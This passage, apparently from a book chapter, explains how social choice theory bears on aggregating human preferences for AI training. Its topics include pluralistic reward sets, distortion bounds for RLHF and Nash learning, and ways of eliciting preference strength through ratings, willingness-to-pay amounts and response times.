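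The chapter illustrates the problem with Amartya Sen's 1970 liberal paradox. Prude and Lewd have one controversial book between them. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

- If Prude decides whether to read it, nobody reading it beats Prude reading it.
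- If Lewd decides whether to read it, Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it.
- Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it.

These three judgements form a cycle. Letting each person decide about their own reading conflicts with a preference they share, so personalisation can't satisfy both principles. A utilitarian could settle the matter by comparing how strongly each of them cares.

When people must share an outcome, personalisation also postpones the problem rather than solving it. Each neighbour can have a chatbot that argues for their favourite bus-stop site, but the council can build only one stop. An AI agent that manages a shared budget can't spend the same money differently for each person.

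### Keeping a set of rewards

Some developers may want to preserve disagreement without recording who holds which view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each one a share of the total weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the combined weight of the models that score the first response higher equals the fraction of raters who prefer it.

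For our five raters, one reward model could rank A over B over C with a weight of 60%, because three raters have that ranking, and another could rank B over C over A with a weight of 40%, for the other two. Calibration depends only on the order within each reward model, so the definition requires no assumption about how far apart the options are.

A small set can be approximately calibrated even for a large population. The researchers prove that the number of reward models needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error allowed. In tests on four datasets, they trained up to eight reward models, adding each one to correct the errors of those before it. Sets of two to four usually matched how raters split better than any single reward model could if it had to take one side on every pair.

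Matching every pair doesn't mean that the set contains the raters' real rankings. Suppose the population splits evenly on all three pairs of A, B and C. Either of these sets would be perfectly calibrated:

- Half the weight on A over B over C, and half on C over B over A.
- Half the weight on B over A over C, and half on C over A over B.

B is never first in one set but is first half the time in the other. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest asking raters for longer rankings or for their favourite from a larger list.

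What happens to the disagreement depends on how the developer uses the set. Showing several answers lets users choose. Matching each user to a reward model personalises the answers. Combining the answers into one consensus statement requires another pooling rule. Halpern and colleagues also suggest picking one of the trained chatbots at random, according to its weight, which is close to picking a rater at random.

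### Drawing a rater at random

The simplest version draws one rater at random and chooses that rater's favourite option. For the five raters, this gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. It needs no assumption about spacing, and no rater can gain by misreporting their favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that a pooled reward model can be equivalent to following a random rater, so a developer may already have adopted something like this rule unintentionally.

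Choosing this rule deliberately can plausibly be defended as fair, because everybody has the same chance of deciding. A minority that would lose every majority vote gets its preferred outcome in proportion to its size. In the college example, the chatbot would mention Pell Grants 20% of the time. This would raise average utility by 0.64 units, whereas majority rule wouldn't raise it at all and always mentioning the grants would raise it by 3.2. The students who need the grants get some influence, but the rule doesn't give them more to reflect their need.

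The rule can also miss a good compromise. Suppose half the raters rank A over B over C, the other half rank C over B over A, and everyone likes B almost as much as their favourite. A random draw never picks B. The rule could do much more harm if one rater in a hundred wanted the chatbot to help with something dangerous, because it would then help in about one case in a hundred.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population while limiting the damage to calibration. For sensitive questions, they also recommend neutral answers or refusals. These restrictions are sensible, but they give some views no weight, so the developer needs a reason for them other than equal chances for all.

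### Choosing whom to ask

Developers also influence whose preferences count by choosing whom to ask for feedback. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who can afford human labels for only 20% of comparisons and uses AI predictions for the rest. The predictions are better for some people than for others, so the developer has to decide whose labels to buy.

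Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition, scores how accurately the training labels represent each person. If the AI gives a 70% chance that Ana prefers the first answer, the squared error is 0.09 if she does and 0.49 if she doesn't. A human label reduces the error to 0. Ana's score, U, is 1 minus her average error. Other AI models estimate these errors in advance, and the method repeatedly buys the label with the largest value of approximately

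expected reduction in error × priority × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The developer sets each person's priority and the number ρ. If ρ is 1, only the priority and the expected improvement matter. If ρ is −5, the same improvement counts about 1.6 times as much for someone with a score of 0.77 as for someone with 0.87.

The researchers tested the method on four collections of simulated people with synthetic preferences. In one version, a randomly chosen tenth of the people had double priority and ρ was −5. The table gives the range of scores across the collections, as percentages.

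| Labels | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI predictions only | 81.3–81.9 | 77.1–77.9 | 80.1–82.3 |
| 20% human labels, chosen at random | 85.0–85.5 | 81.7–82.3 | 84.6–85.5 |
| 20% chosen by the method, equal priority, ρ = 1 | 89.8–90.4 | 87.1–87.8 | 89.5–90.5 |
| 20% chosen by the method, double priority, ρ = −5 | 89.7–90.2 | 86.8–87.2 | 93.5–94.4 |

Changing both settings from equal priority and ρ = 1 raised the priority group's score by about 4 points and lowered the average score by at most 0.2 points. Doubling the priority with ρ still at 1 raised the group's score by 9 to 10 points, but other people lost more. The researchers then trained a model on the labels chosen with double priority and ρ = −5. Its average improvement in predicting people's preferences was 75% to 86% of the improvement from using true labels throughout.

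The choice of priorities mattered much less after training. In the two collections where the researchers compared four settings, each measure of how well the model predicted the preferences of people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points. Choosing labels with this method instead of at random improved those measures by at least 0.37 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding the AI's mistakes rather than deciding whose to correct first.

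Unlike the max-min rule for rewards, this method compares people on a scale with a meaningful zero and unit, because an error of 0.09 means the same for Ana as for Ben. But it compares the accuracy of their labels, not the strength of their preferences. A wrong label about Ana's taste in punctuation counts as much as an equally wrong label about medical advice that Ben depends on. The developer could raise Ben's priority, but would need a reason from outside the labels.

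The trained model also uses each person's profile, so it can learn that Ana and Ben want different things without choosing between them. If one answer had to serve both, the developer would still need a pooling rule.

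## How much welfare is lost when strength is not observed?

Without information about preference strength, a pooling rule will sometimes pick an option with low average utility. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of how large this loss can be, called distortion. It is the largest possible ratio of the best option's average utility to that of the option the rule picks, across all utilities the raters could have, given their rankings. A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the best option, while a distortion of 3 means it may achieve only a third of the average utility that was available.

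The ratio has no limit unless we restrict the utilities, since one rater's could be a million times larger than everyone else's. Researchers usually assume that each rater's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this assumption, the worst case has each rater giving equal utility to their top few options and 0 to the rest. This lets us find the worst cases for our five raters by hand.

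| Option picked | Worst case for the majority | Worst case for the minority | Average utility of A | Average utility of B | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Like all three equally | Care only about B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |
| B | Care only about A | Like all three equally | 0.73 | 0.13 | 5.5 |

Picking A is safer than picking B. A lottery that picks A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time is safer still, with a distortion of about 1.6, because whenever the utilities make one a terrible choice, the other is a good one.

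These figures assume that everyone's utilities have the same total. If everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 instead, picking A has a distortion of 5/3 and picking B has a distortion of 3/2, so B becomes the safer choice.

### Why the worst case grows with the number of options

Suppose three raters rank four options:

- Ana ranks A over X over B over C.
- Ben ranks B over X over C over A.
- Cal ranks C over X over A over B.

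X has the highest Borda score, with 6 points to 4 for each of the others, and it beats each of them by two votes to one. But nobody ranks X first, so if each rater cares only about their favourite, X has an average utility of 0 and each of the others has 1/3. The Borda rule therefore has unbounded distortion, as does any rule that always picks an option that beats all the others head to head.

With m options, the distortion of plurality voting is at most m². The winner comes first for at least 1/m of the raters, and a rater's favourite must have a utility of at least 1/m, so the winner's average utility is at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that no deterministic rule can improve on this rate of growth. They count the classical theory's recommendation of plurality voting against the theory, since few social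 choice theorists favour that rule.

Suppose a rule picks A in the example above. Ana may like all four options equally, and the other two raters may get nothing from A, which gives A an average utility of 1/12. C could then average 19/36, which is 6.3 times as much. The square arises because, with more options in the same pattern, A's supporters can be a smaller share of the raters and each can also get less from A.

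Picking one of the four options at random, each with the same chance, gives every rater an expected utility of 1/4 and lowers the distortion to about 2.1. Under the best randomised rules, distortion grows with the square root of m. Boutilier and colleagues proved that no rule can do better, and later researchers found a rule that achieves this rate.

Even a lottery can't avoid this growth. Suppose there are 100 options, and ten of them are each the favourite of a tenth of the raters. Any lottery must give at least one of these ten a chance of 10% or less. If its supporters value only that option, and everyone else values all 100 equally, the option's average welfare is 0.109, while the lottery's is at most 0.019.

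A chatbot has far more than 100 possible responses, so these limits are nearly useless for AI training as they stand. One alternative is to assume that utilities are weighted sums of d features. Under this assumption, *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) proves that the distortion of the best randomised rule that knows each option's features grows with the square root of d, regardless of the number of options. The distortion of the paper's deterministic rule grows no faster than d³.

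### When raters' choices are partly random

Rankings can lose so much welfare in the worst case because a rater who strongly prefers A to B gives the same ranking as one who was only breaking a tie. Gölz and colleagues study raters who choose with some randomness. A rater who barely prefers A picks it over B only slightly more than half the time, so the choices of many raters carry some information about strength.

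In their model, each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option. Raters choose between pairs according to the Bradley–Terry model, and all have the same choice consistency β. In the main case, each rater makes one comparison, nobody knows which comparisons came from similar raters, and the number of raters is unlimited. When β is 5, a rater who has utility 1 for one option and 0 for another picks the first 99.3% of the time.

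Pooled comparisons still understate strong preferences relative to weak ones, because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. At β = 5, one rater with a gap of 1 adds 0.49 expected wins beyond an even split, while ten raters with gaps of 0.1 add 1.22 in total.

Gölz and colleagues limit the damage by trapping the curve between two straight lines. One has the slope of the curve at a gap of 0, and the other joins the points on the curve at gaps of 0 and 1. At β = 5, if a rater's utility for x exceeds their utility for y by g, then

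0.49g ≤ P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25g

From this it follows that, whichever option the rater prefers,

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25u(x) − 0.49u(y)

If the rater prefers x, the left side is at most 1.25u(x) − 1.25u(y), and the right side is at least that large because it subtracts less of u(y). If the rater prefers y, the left side is at most 0.49u(x) − 0.49u(y), and the right side is at least that large because it adds more of u(x). Both steps require nonnegative utilities. Because the right side is a weighted sum of utilities, the inequality still holds when we replace the rater's chance of picking x with x's win rate in the whole population, and the rater's utilities with their population averages.

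### The guarantee for Nash learning

Nash learning trains a chatbot that no rival can beat on average in raters' comparisons. In particular, the option with the highest average utility can't beat it, so its win rate against that option is at least 1/2. Putting this into the inequality gives

0 ≤ 1.25 × (Nash learning's average utility) − 0.49 × (best average utility)

The best average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.49, or about 2.5, times what Nash learning achieves. For any β, the ratio of the two slopes is

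(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The method does not require the raters' utilities or the value of β, and the proof holds for any mix of comparisons in the data.

### A hidden minority

No rule can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per rater. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which a small group cares a great deal about one option, a. At β = 5, the numbers can be as follows:

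| | Share of raters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Picks a over b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Majority | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.199 | 0.080 | 50.0% |

Each option wins half the comparisons, but a's average utility is about 2.5 times b's. With only these two options, tossing a coin would give an average of 0.14, and a would be only 1.4 times as good. But suppose there are 99 options that everyone values exactly as they value b. Every comparison among the 100 options is now an even split, so the data don't identify a. Any rule must pick some option no more than 1% of the time, and that option could be a. The rule then averages about 0.081. If we add more options, make the minority smaller, and lower the majority's utility for b, the ratio of a's average to the rule's approaches 2.53, the same limit as for Nash learning.

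Neither more data nor knowing β would help. Siththaranjan and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues had already shown that pooled comparisons don't always reveal which option has the highest average utility. The hidden minority example shows how much welfare can be lost as a result, even under a rule designed with this problem in mind.

### The guarantee for Borda and RLHF

A pooled reward model ranks options by their Borda scores, so RLHF chooses the Borda winner when there is no penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour. Gölz and colleagues use the straight-line bounds twice to limit the Borda rule's distortion. First, the Borda winner wins at least half its comparisons, so the average utility of its opponents can be at most about 2.5 times its own. Second, the best option wins no more often than the Borda winner, which limits how far its average utility can exceed a combination of the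 winner's and the opponents'. Together, the two steps limit the distortion to the square of the first step's factor, or about 6.4.

They don't know whether the worst case is that bad, but they prove that it is always worse than the worst case for Nash learning. The table applies their formulas to several values of β.

| β | Picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
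|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as raters become more consistent, because random errors are the only evidence of preference strength in these data. The limits on distortion grow without bound as β increases. Gölz and colleagues consider a β of about 4.6, at which raters pick the worst possible option over the best 1% of the time. Nash learning then has a distortion of about 2.3, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case.

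### When the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour

RLHF can do much worse than the Borda rule when a penalty keeps the chatbot close to a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. In a construction from Gölz and colleagues, here with β = 10, about one rater in 2,200 wants only response b.

| Response | Utility to one rater in 2,200 | Utility to everyone else | Average utility |
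|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.00045 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 |

Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often (0.050% of the time, compared with 0.035% for a). The few raters who favor b reliably choose it over c, while a's advantage with everyone else falls on the flat part of the curve, where it barely changes how often a beats c. If nearly all the comparisons involving a or b are against c, the reward model gives b a higher reward than a, although a would win 73% of direct comparisons between them.

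This would do no harm if the chatbot could learn to give c. But suppose the reference model almost never produces c and the penalty is too strong for training to change that. The chatbot must then choose between a and b, and RLHF pushes it towards b, whose average utility is about 220 times lower than a's. In constructions like this one, the loss grows exponentially with β. Nash learning's limit at β = 10 is still 5, because its rival must stay close to the same reference model. The comparisons that count are therefore between responses the chatbot could really give.

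The example relies on a large mismatch, since c dominates the comparisons but hardly ever appears in the chatbot's own output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When the compared responses come from the same distribution as the reference model's output, a version of RLHF that limits the size of rewards has distortion that grows only in proportion to β, which matches the best possible rule up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly with β times B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of how much more or less common a response is in one distribution than in the other.

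The argument against RLHF is therefore weaker than the 2025 results suggested. A developer should be close to the favourable case when collecting comparisons between the chatbot's own responses, but may not be when reusing comparisons of other models' responses.

Distortion also depends on which pairs raters compare. Gölz and colleagues prove that if some pairs appear more often than chance would produce, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at any β. They apply this to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous responses. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and its top model could in principle be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

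### Are losses this large in practice?

A rule may do much better on real populations than on worst cases, which are designed to make it fail. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, generated one comparison for each person in the training data, and evaluated the results on other people's ratings. The comparisons had no errors apart from ties broken at random, so the theory gave no guarantee.

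For each of six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children, they divided the average rating the group would have given under its best single lottery by the average rating it actually gave. Under Nash learning, this ratio averaged 1.28 for whichever group did worst. Serving everyone a random coffee did better, at 1.12, because Nash learning raised the average rating in the whole population at some groups' expense. Their own method, which lets the lottery depend on which groups a person belongs to, gave 1.08.

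They also prove that their method gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population. At β = 4 that guarantee is about 2.1, and the measured figure for the worst group was 1.09. The gap is encouraging, but a choice among four coffees can't go as badly wrong as a medical or political one. The test also assumes that one person's rating of 8 means the same as another's.

### What a second comparison adds

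Suppose two responses each win half their comparisons. The raters may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each response. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per rater can't distinguish these two cases. Someone who only wants to maximise average utility may not mind, since the averages could be equal in both. But a response that gives everyone 2 units of utility seems fairer than one that gives half of them 3 and the other half 1, and a developer who wants to favour the first needs to be able to tell them apart.

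A second comparison from the same rater can help distinguish indifferent raters from sharply split ones. Suppose we ask each rater about the same trade-off in two different prompts, so that they can't repeat a remembered answer. Indifferent raters will favour the same side both times in about half of cases. If the raters are sharply split, with utility gaps of 1 and a β of 5, they will do so in 98.7% of cases.

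In the hidden-minority case, we could ask each rater to compare a with two different options like b. If each rater's errors are independent, a wins both comparisons 31% of the time, while an option like b wins both of its comparisons 25% of the time. We can tell from this difference that a is the option that divides people.

But two comparisons of this kind don't show which side feels strongly. If a fifth of raters hated a and everyone else slightly preferred it, a would also win both comparisons 31% of the time, even though it would be the worst option instead of the best. A third comparison would help distinguish the two cases, because a would win all three 24% of the time if the minority loved it and 19% if they hated it.

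Most familiar rules don't use these patterns. Gölz and colleagues adjust the example so that the majority likes the other options very slightly more, and option a narrowly loses to each of them. They prove that extra comparisons per rater don't improve the guarantee for any rule that gives such an option at most a 1/m chance, where m is the number of options. These rules include the Borda rule and maximal lotteries. To benefit from the extra information, a rule must sometimes give more than a 1/m chance to an option that loses every head-to-head vote, which may be hard to defend to the people who voted against it.

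### Few queries and graded answers

With stronger assumptions about how preferences are structured, even one comparison can be enough to maximise average utility. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, describe each response by a list of features and each rater by a vector of weights on those features. They assume that every rater's vector has length 1, that raters always pick the response with the higher utility, and that the researcher can find pairs of responses that differ in any chosen direction.

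Suppose we ask one rater about pairs that differ in random directions, and each time draw an arrow of fixed length from the losing response towards the winning one. By symmetry, the parts perpendicular to the rater's weights cancel out, so the average arrow points in the direction of those weights. Its length is the same for every rater. We can therefore collect one arrow from each of many raters and average them to get the population's average weights on a known scale, which is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

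This doesn't contradict the hidden-minority result, because fixing the length of the arrows adds information. A rater who cares little about one difference between responses must care more about some other difference, and comparisons in other directions will show it. But fixing the length is also an assumption about how much weight each rater gets. Doubling the length of one rater's arrow would make their utilities count twice as much without changing their choices.

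One comparison per rater still doesn't show how unequal people's utilities are. Suppose that in one population half the raters' arrows point north and half point south, while in a second population the arrows are spread evenly around the compass. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations. But a response to the north would delight half of the first population and dismay the other half, while many people in the second would hardly care.

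Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater reveal the entire distribution of weights, even when raters make random errors. A single graded answer is also enough if it shows whether the rater's utility gap exceeds a known threshold, as a button marked "strongly prefer" might. With the full distribution, a developer can pursue any goal that depends on people's utilities, such as penalising inequality or choosing a set of responses so that most people like at least one. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar result for raters who pick the best of three responses.

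### Does distortion assume the comparison it needs?

An economist who rejects comparisons of preference strength can object that these results assume what they are meant to measure. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and give everyone the same β. Brodkey and colleagues state the second assumption explicitly. Together, the two assumptions turn the randomness of people's choices into a common unit of utility, and no one can say that a rule has lost utility without such a unit.

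In the hidden-minority case, suppose the majority value b at 1, not 0.1, but choose carelessly, with a β of 0.5 instead of 5. The product of β and the utility gap is still 0.5, so they make the same choices as before. But b now averages 0.80 while a still averages 0.20, so b is four times as good as a instead of less than half as good.

If carelessness could vary without limit, no rule could guarantee any fixed share of the best possible welfare. For example, 99% of raters might want a but answer almost at random, while 1% want anything but a and answer just carefully enough to balance them. Every comparison would then split evenly, and with enough options a rule would almost certainly choose something other than a, even though a is 99 times as good as each of the others.

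Unlike a utilitarian ranking, distortion also requires utilities to have a meaningful zero. If we add 1 to everyone's utilities in the original hidden-minority case, nobody's choices change and a is still better than b by the same amount. But the averages become 1.20 and 1.08, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.1. Whether the loss is serious depends on what a utility of 0 represents, which we can't learn from the comparisons.

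Any claim about lost welfare needs some standard for measuring it, and Gölz and colleagues make weaker assumptions than the classical ones. They don't require everyone's utilities to have the same total or to span an equally large range.

The objection weakens the guarantees more than the impossibility results. If raters differ in consistency, Nash learning's limit of 2.5 at β = 5 may not hold. But dropping the assumption of a common β only adds populations that a rule must handle, so the best possible guarantee can't improve. Even if everyone's utilities share a scale and everyone is equally consistent, a rule given one anonymous comparison per rater can miss an option two and a half times as good as the one it chooses.

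## Can raters report strength on comparable scales?

Comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, but we can ask raters directly. They can score each option from 1 to 5, mark a preference as slight or strong, or name a price. Honest answers from the five raters would give us the spacing s, but they would give us the weight w only if a point, or a pound, meant the same to everyone.

### How differently raters use the same scale

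In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same paintings in two ways. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting worked in three panels of five, and each panel judged 50 paintings of one type, such as landscapes. The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed. Each panel covered 612 of its 1,225 possible pairs.

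The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. The panels saw different paintings, which may explain part of this variation. But all the experts had studied reference paintings that illustrated the score levels and could look at them again while rating, so most surveys would probably produce larger differences.

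These habits affect how much each expert counts. Suppose one expert scores 40% of the paintings 1, another 40% 5, and the rest 3. A second expert scores 5% of them 1, another 5% 5, and spreads the rest evenly over 2, 3 and 4. The standard deviation is about 1.8 for the first expert's scores and 1 for the second's. If we average their scores, differences between the first expert's scores count almost twice as much, whether that expert has stronger opinions or just likes the ends of the scale.

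Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.80 when the rankings came from comparisons and 0.70 when they came from scores. All five experts gave the same answer on 42% of the pairs they compared directly, and on 29% of the same pairs when Zhao and colleagues worked out the answers from the scores. Some of that gap comes from having only five score levels, which forces many ties. The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time, against 7 for the scores. They also didn't remove personal habits altogether, since the share of ties ranged from 0% to 26%.

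### When scores beat rankings

Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that when each item has one true value, raters' scores can provide usable information beyond their order, even if the raters' scales differ in unknown ways.

In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two reviewers each read one of two papers, and a coin toss decides who reads which. A reviewer's score rises with the paper's true value but can otherwise depend on it in any way. Each reviewer has read only one paper, so anyone relying on rankings can only guess which is better. Picking the paper with the higher score is no better than guessing if one reviewer always scores higher than the other, because this rule then picks whichever paper that reviewer read and is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that every rule without a random element fails to beat guessing in some case.

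Their solution is to pick the higher-scoring paper with a probability that grows with the difference d between the two scores:

P(pick the higher score) = 1/2 + (1/2) × d / (1 + d)

Suppose the papers' true values are 0.8 and 0.5. A strict reviewer reports the true value and a generous one adds 1.

| Who reads the better paper | Its score | Score of the worse paper | Chance of picking the better paper |
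|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 0.8 | 1.5 | 29% |
| Generous reviewer | 1.8 | 0.5 | 78% |

The two cases are equally likely, so the rule is right 54% of the time. It works because the generous reviewer's bonus adds to the real difference in one case and works against it in the other. In general, if we add up the better paper's lead in the two cases, we get

[strict(better) − strict(worse)] + [generous(better) − generous(worse)]

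Both brackets are positive because each reviewer would have scored the better paper higher. So if the score difference points the wrong way in one case, it is larger and points the right way in the other, and the rule gives more weight to larger differences.

The advantage can be tiny. If the generous reviewer adds 100 instead of 1, the rule is right about 50.001% of the time. If the scales matched and both reviewers reported true values, picking the higher score would always be right, but the randomised rule would be right only 62% of the time for these two papers. Wang and Shah extend the method to many reviewers and longer lists of items, but the extensions still need random assignment. Anyone who knows roughly how reviewers' scales differ can probably do better.

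The theorem doesn't help when raters want different things. Suppose Ana scores option A at 3 and B at 1, while Ben scores A at 2 and B at 5. If we ask one of them about A and the other about B, assigned at random, the rule picks A 46% of the time. If Ana doubles all her numbers, it picks A 63% of the time. Because Ana and Ben disagree, one of the two brackets is negative, and the rule favours whichever option has the higher total score. That total depends on the unit each rater uses.

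### Combining ratings with comparisons

Even when raters agree on the order, simple ratings can be an inefficient way to recover it. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study raters who give an item a thumbs-up if its value exceeds a personal threshold. A rater can separate two items only if their threshold lies between the items' values. If everyone had the same threshold, a thousand raters would provide no more information than one, so people must differ somewhat in how they use the scale. But nobody knows a new rater's threshold, and most raters can't separate two similar items. A nearly perfect ranking of n items therefore needs on the order of n² raters. About n log n well-chosen comparisons are enough for the same task, which for 100 items means hundreds instead of thousands.

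But ratings are usually quicker than comparisons, so it may be best to use both. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, so that it can fit ratings and comparisons together. The paper simulated 100 items and gave each method the same budget. When pairs were chosen at random and errors on all items counted equally, a mixture was no better than comparisons alone.

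Mixing ratings and comparisons did help when accuracy mattered most for the best items and a comparison used several times as much of the budget as a rating. The researchers used ratings to find the promising items, then spent the rest of the budget mainly on comparing those. In one test, the weighted correlation with the true values rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to over 0.9 with both. Spending from 10% to 90% of the budget on comparisons worked about equally well. But all ratings in the model have the same neutral point, so the simulations don't include raters with different scales.

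Zhao and colleagues combine the two kinds of data differently. They use paintings that the experts scored almost identically as fixed points for scores of 2, 3 and 4, then use the comparisons to place the other paintings. Two statistical methods gave almost the same results with these fixed points and diverged more without them.

This is a sensible way to put comparisons on a readable scale, and the researchers describe the result as a scale the experts agreed on, not a universal one. This method is harder to use for preferences, because Ana and Ben may both give an answer 3 out of 5 without liking it equally. Matching their scores would give them a common scale only if they already had one.

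### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum argue that AI developers need measures of strength even when they have only one person to satisfy. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B gives slightly better answers on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better if correcting the error is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2.

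The impossibility theorem has a short proof using two models, each better than the other on one prompt. Two possible developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Since they would label every comparison identically, a training method that sees only these labels must pick the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

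Choice frequencies don't solve this, because nearly everyone would reject an obvious spelling error as reliably as dangerous medical advice.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labelers for the most they would pay to get the better response rather than the worse one. In some versions, the labelers compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of using money. The dataset covers more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The labelers reported that naming an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time each pair took. One of them valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was an error message. Another pair, in which both responses were accurate but one was more formal and informative, got 0.13.

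During training, the difference between two rewards should match the stated amount, so each pair adds the following to the loss:

[r(better) − r(worse) − amount]²

On pairs held out from training, a model trained to predict the amounts had 56% lower squared error than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. The amounts therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the second model was not trained to predict amounts.

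The tests of the resulting chatbots are more informative. In the first, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could judge the models as a whole. The researchers checked which method favoured the labeler's preferred model. For the remaining tests in the table, they trained a small language model on the full dataset. Another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the improvements into substance and style.

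| Test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the model the labeler prefers (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Favours the preferred response when it is better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
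| Favours the preferred response when it is better in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts hardly changed how many pairs the model got right. The model did better on pairs labelers considered important and worse on matters of style, which is what the method is meant to do. In a simulation with known rewards, training on amounts also produced an average reward 50% higher than training on comparisons. Results on the real data depended on how strongly training penalised departures from the original model, and with a much weaker penalty, the advantage on the weighted measure grew from 4 points to 28.

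### Whose preferences do the amounts measure?

The amounts came from five people, but Whitfill and Slocum write that theirs is not a social choice problem. They aim to learn a single preference, the developer's, and treat the labelers as sources of information about it. This is reasonable if the developer has firm priorities and the labelers share them. In a small separate test, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time, so their priorities may well have differed.

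Whitfill and Slocum put the amounts on one scale by dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which is the equal-variance method applied to money. They justify this by arguing that rescaling a person's utilities does not change that person's preferences. But in pooled data, multiplying only Ben's amounts by ten makes the model favour improvements on Ben's prompts over improvements on Ana's.

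Suppose Ana offers £1 and £9 for two improvements, and Ben offers £10 and £90 for two others. After the division, their amounts are identical. If Ben offered more only because he is richer, this removes a distortion. But in the training data only one labeler valued each pair, so Ben may have been judging medical advice while Ana judged film trivia. The division would then remove the difference in importance that the method is supposed to capture. Assigning prompts at random would make this unlikely, but it wouldn't help if Ben cared more than Ana about the same prompts.

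Whitfill and Slocum also take the smooth, single-peaked distribution of the combined amounts after the division as a sign that pooling caused no problems. The distribution would look the same if one labeler cared ten times as much as the others, because the division would have removed the difference.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so a developer might learn about preference strength from response times, without asking raters anything more. In the economic theory paper *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) work out which properties of hidden quantities, such as preference intensity and willingness to pay, can be detected from response times.

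A slow reader isn't necessarily indifferent, though. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within each rater's own answers. Suppose Ana takes 1.2 seconds over one pair of responses and 2.3 over another, while Ben takes 4 and 9. The method treats each rater's first preference as the stronger of their two, but it doesn't treat Ana's preferences as stronger than Ben's because she was faster. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the pairs that each rater decided faster.

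In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, the method predicted choices as well as a standard Bradley–Terry fit with 61% to 83% of the data. It did poorly with real response times from 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this was because the workers also had to spend time grading and justifying their choices. Using the workers' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance.

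Ranking pairs by how many of four raters agreed worked better and raised the benchmark score by 3 points. This is useful for training, but all four raters can agree on a choice that hardly matters to any of them.

Comparing response times only within each rater also means we can't measure weight. If every choice mattered twice as much to Ben, he might answer all of them faster, but their order from fastest to slowest would be the same.

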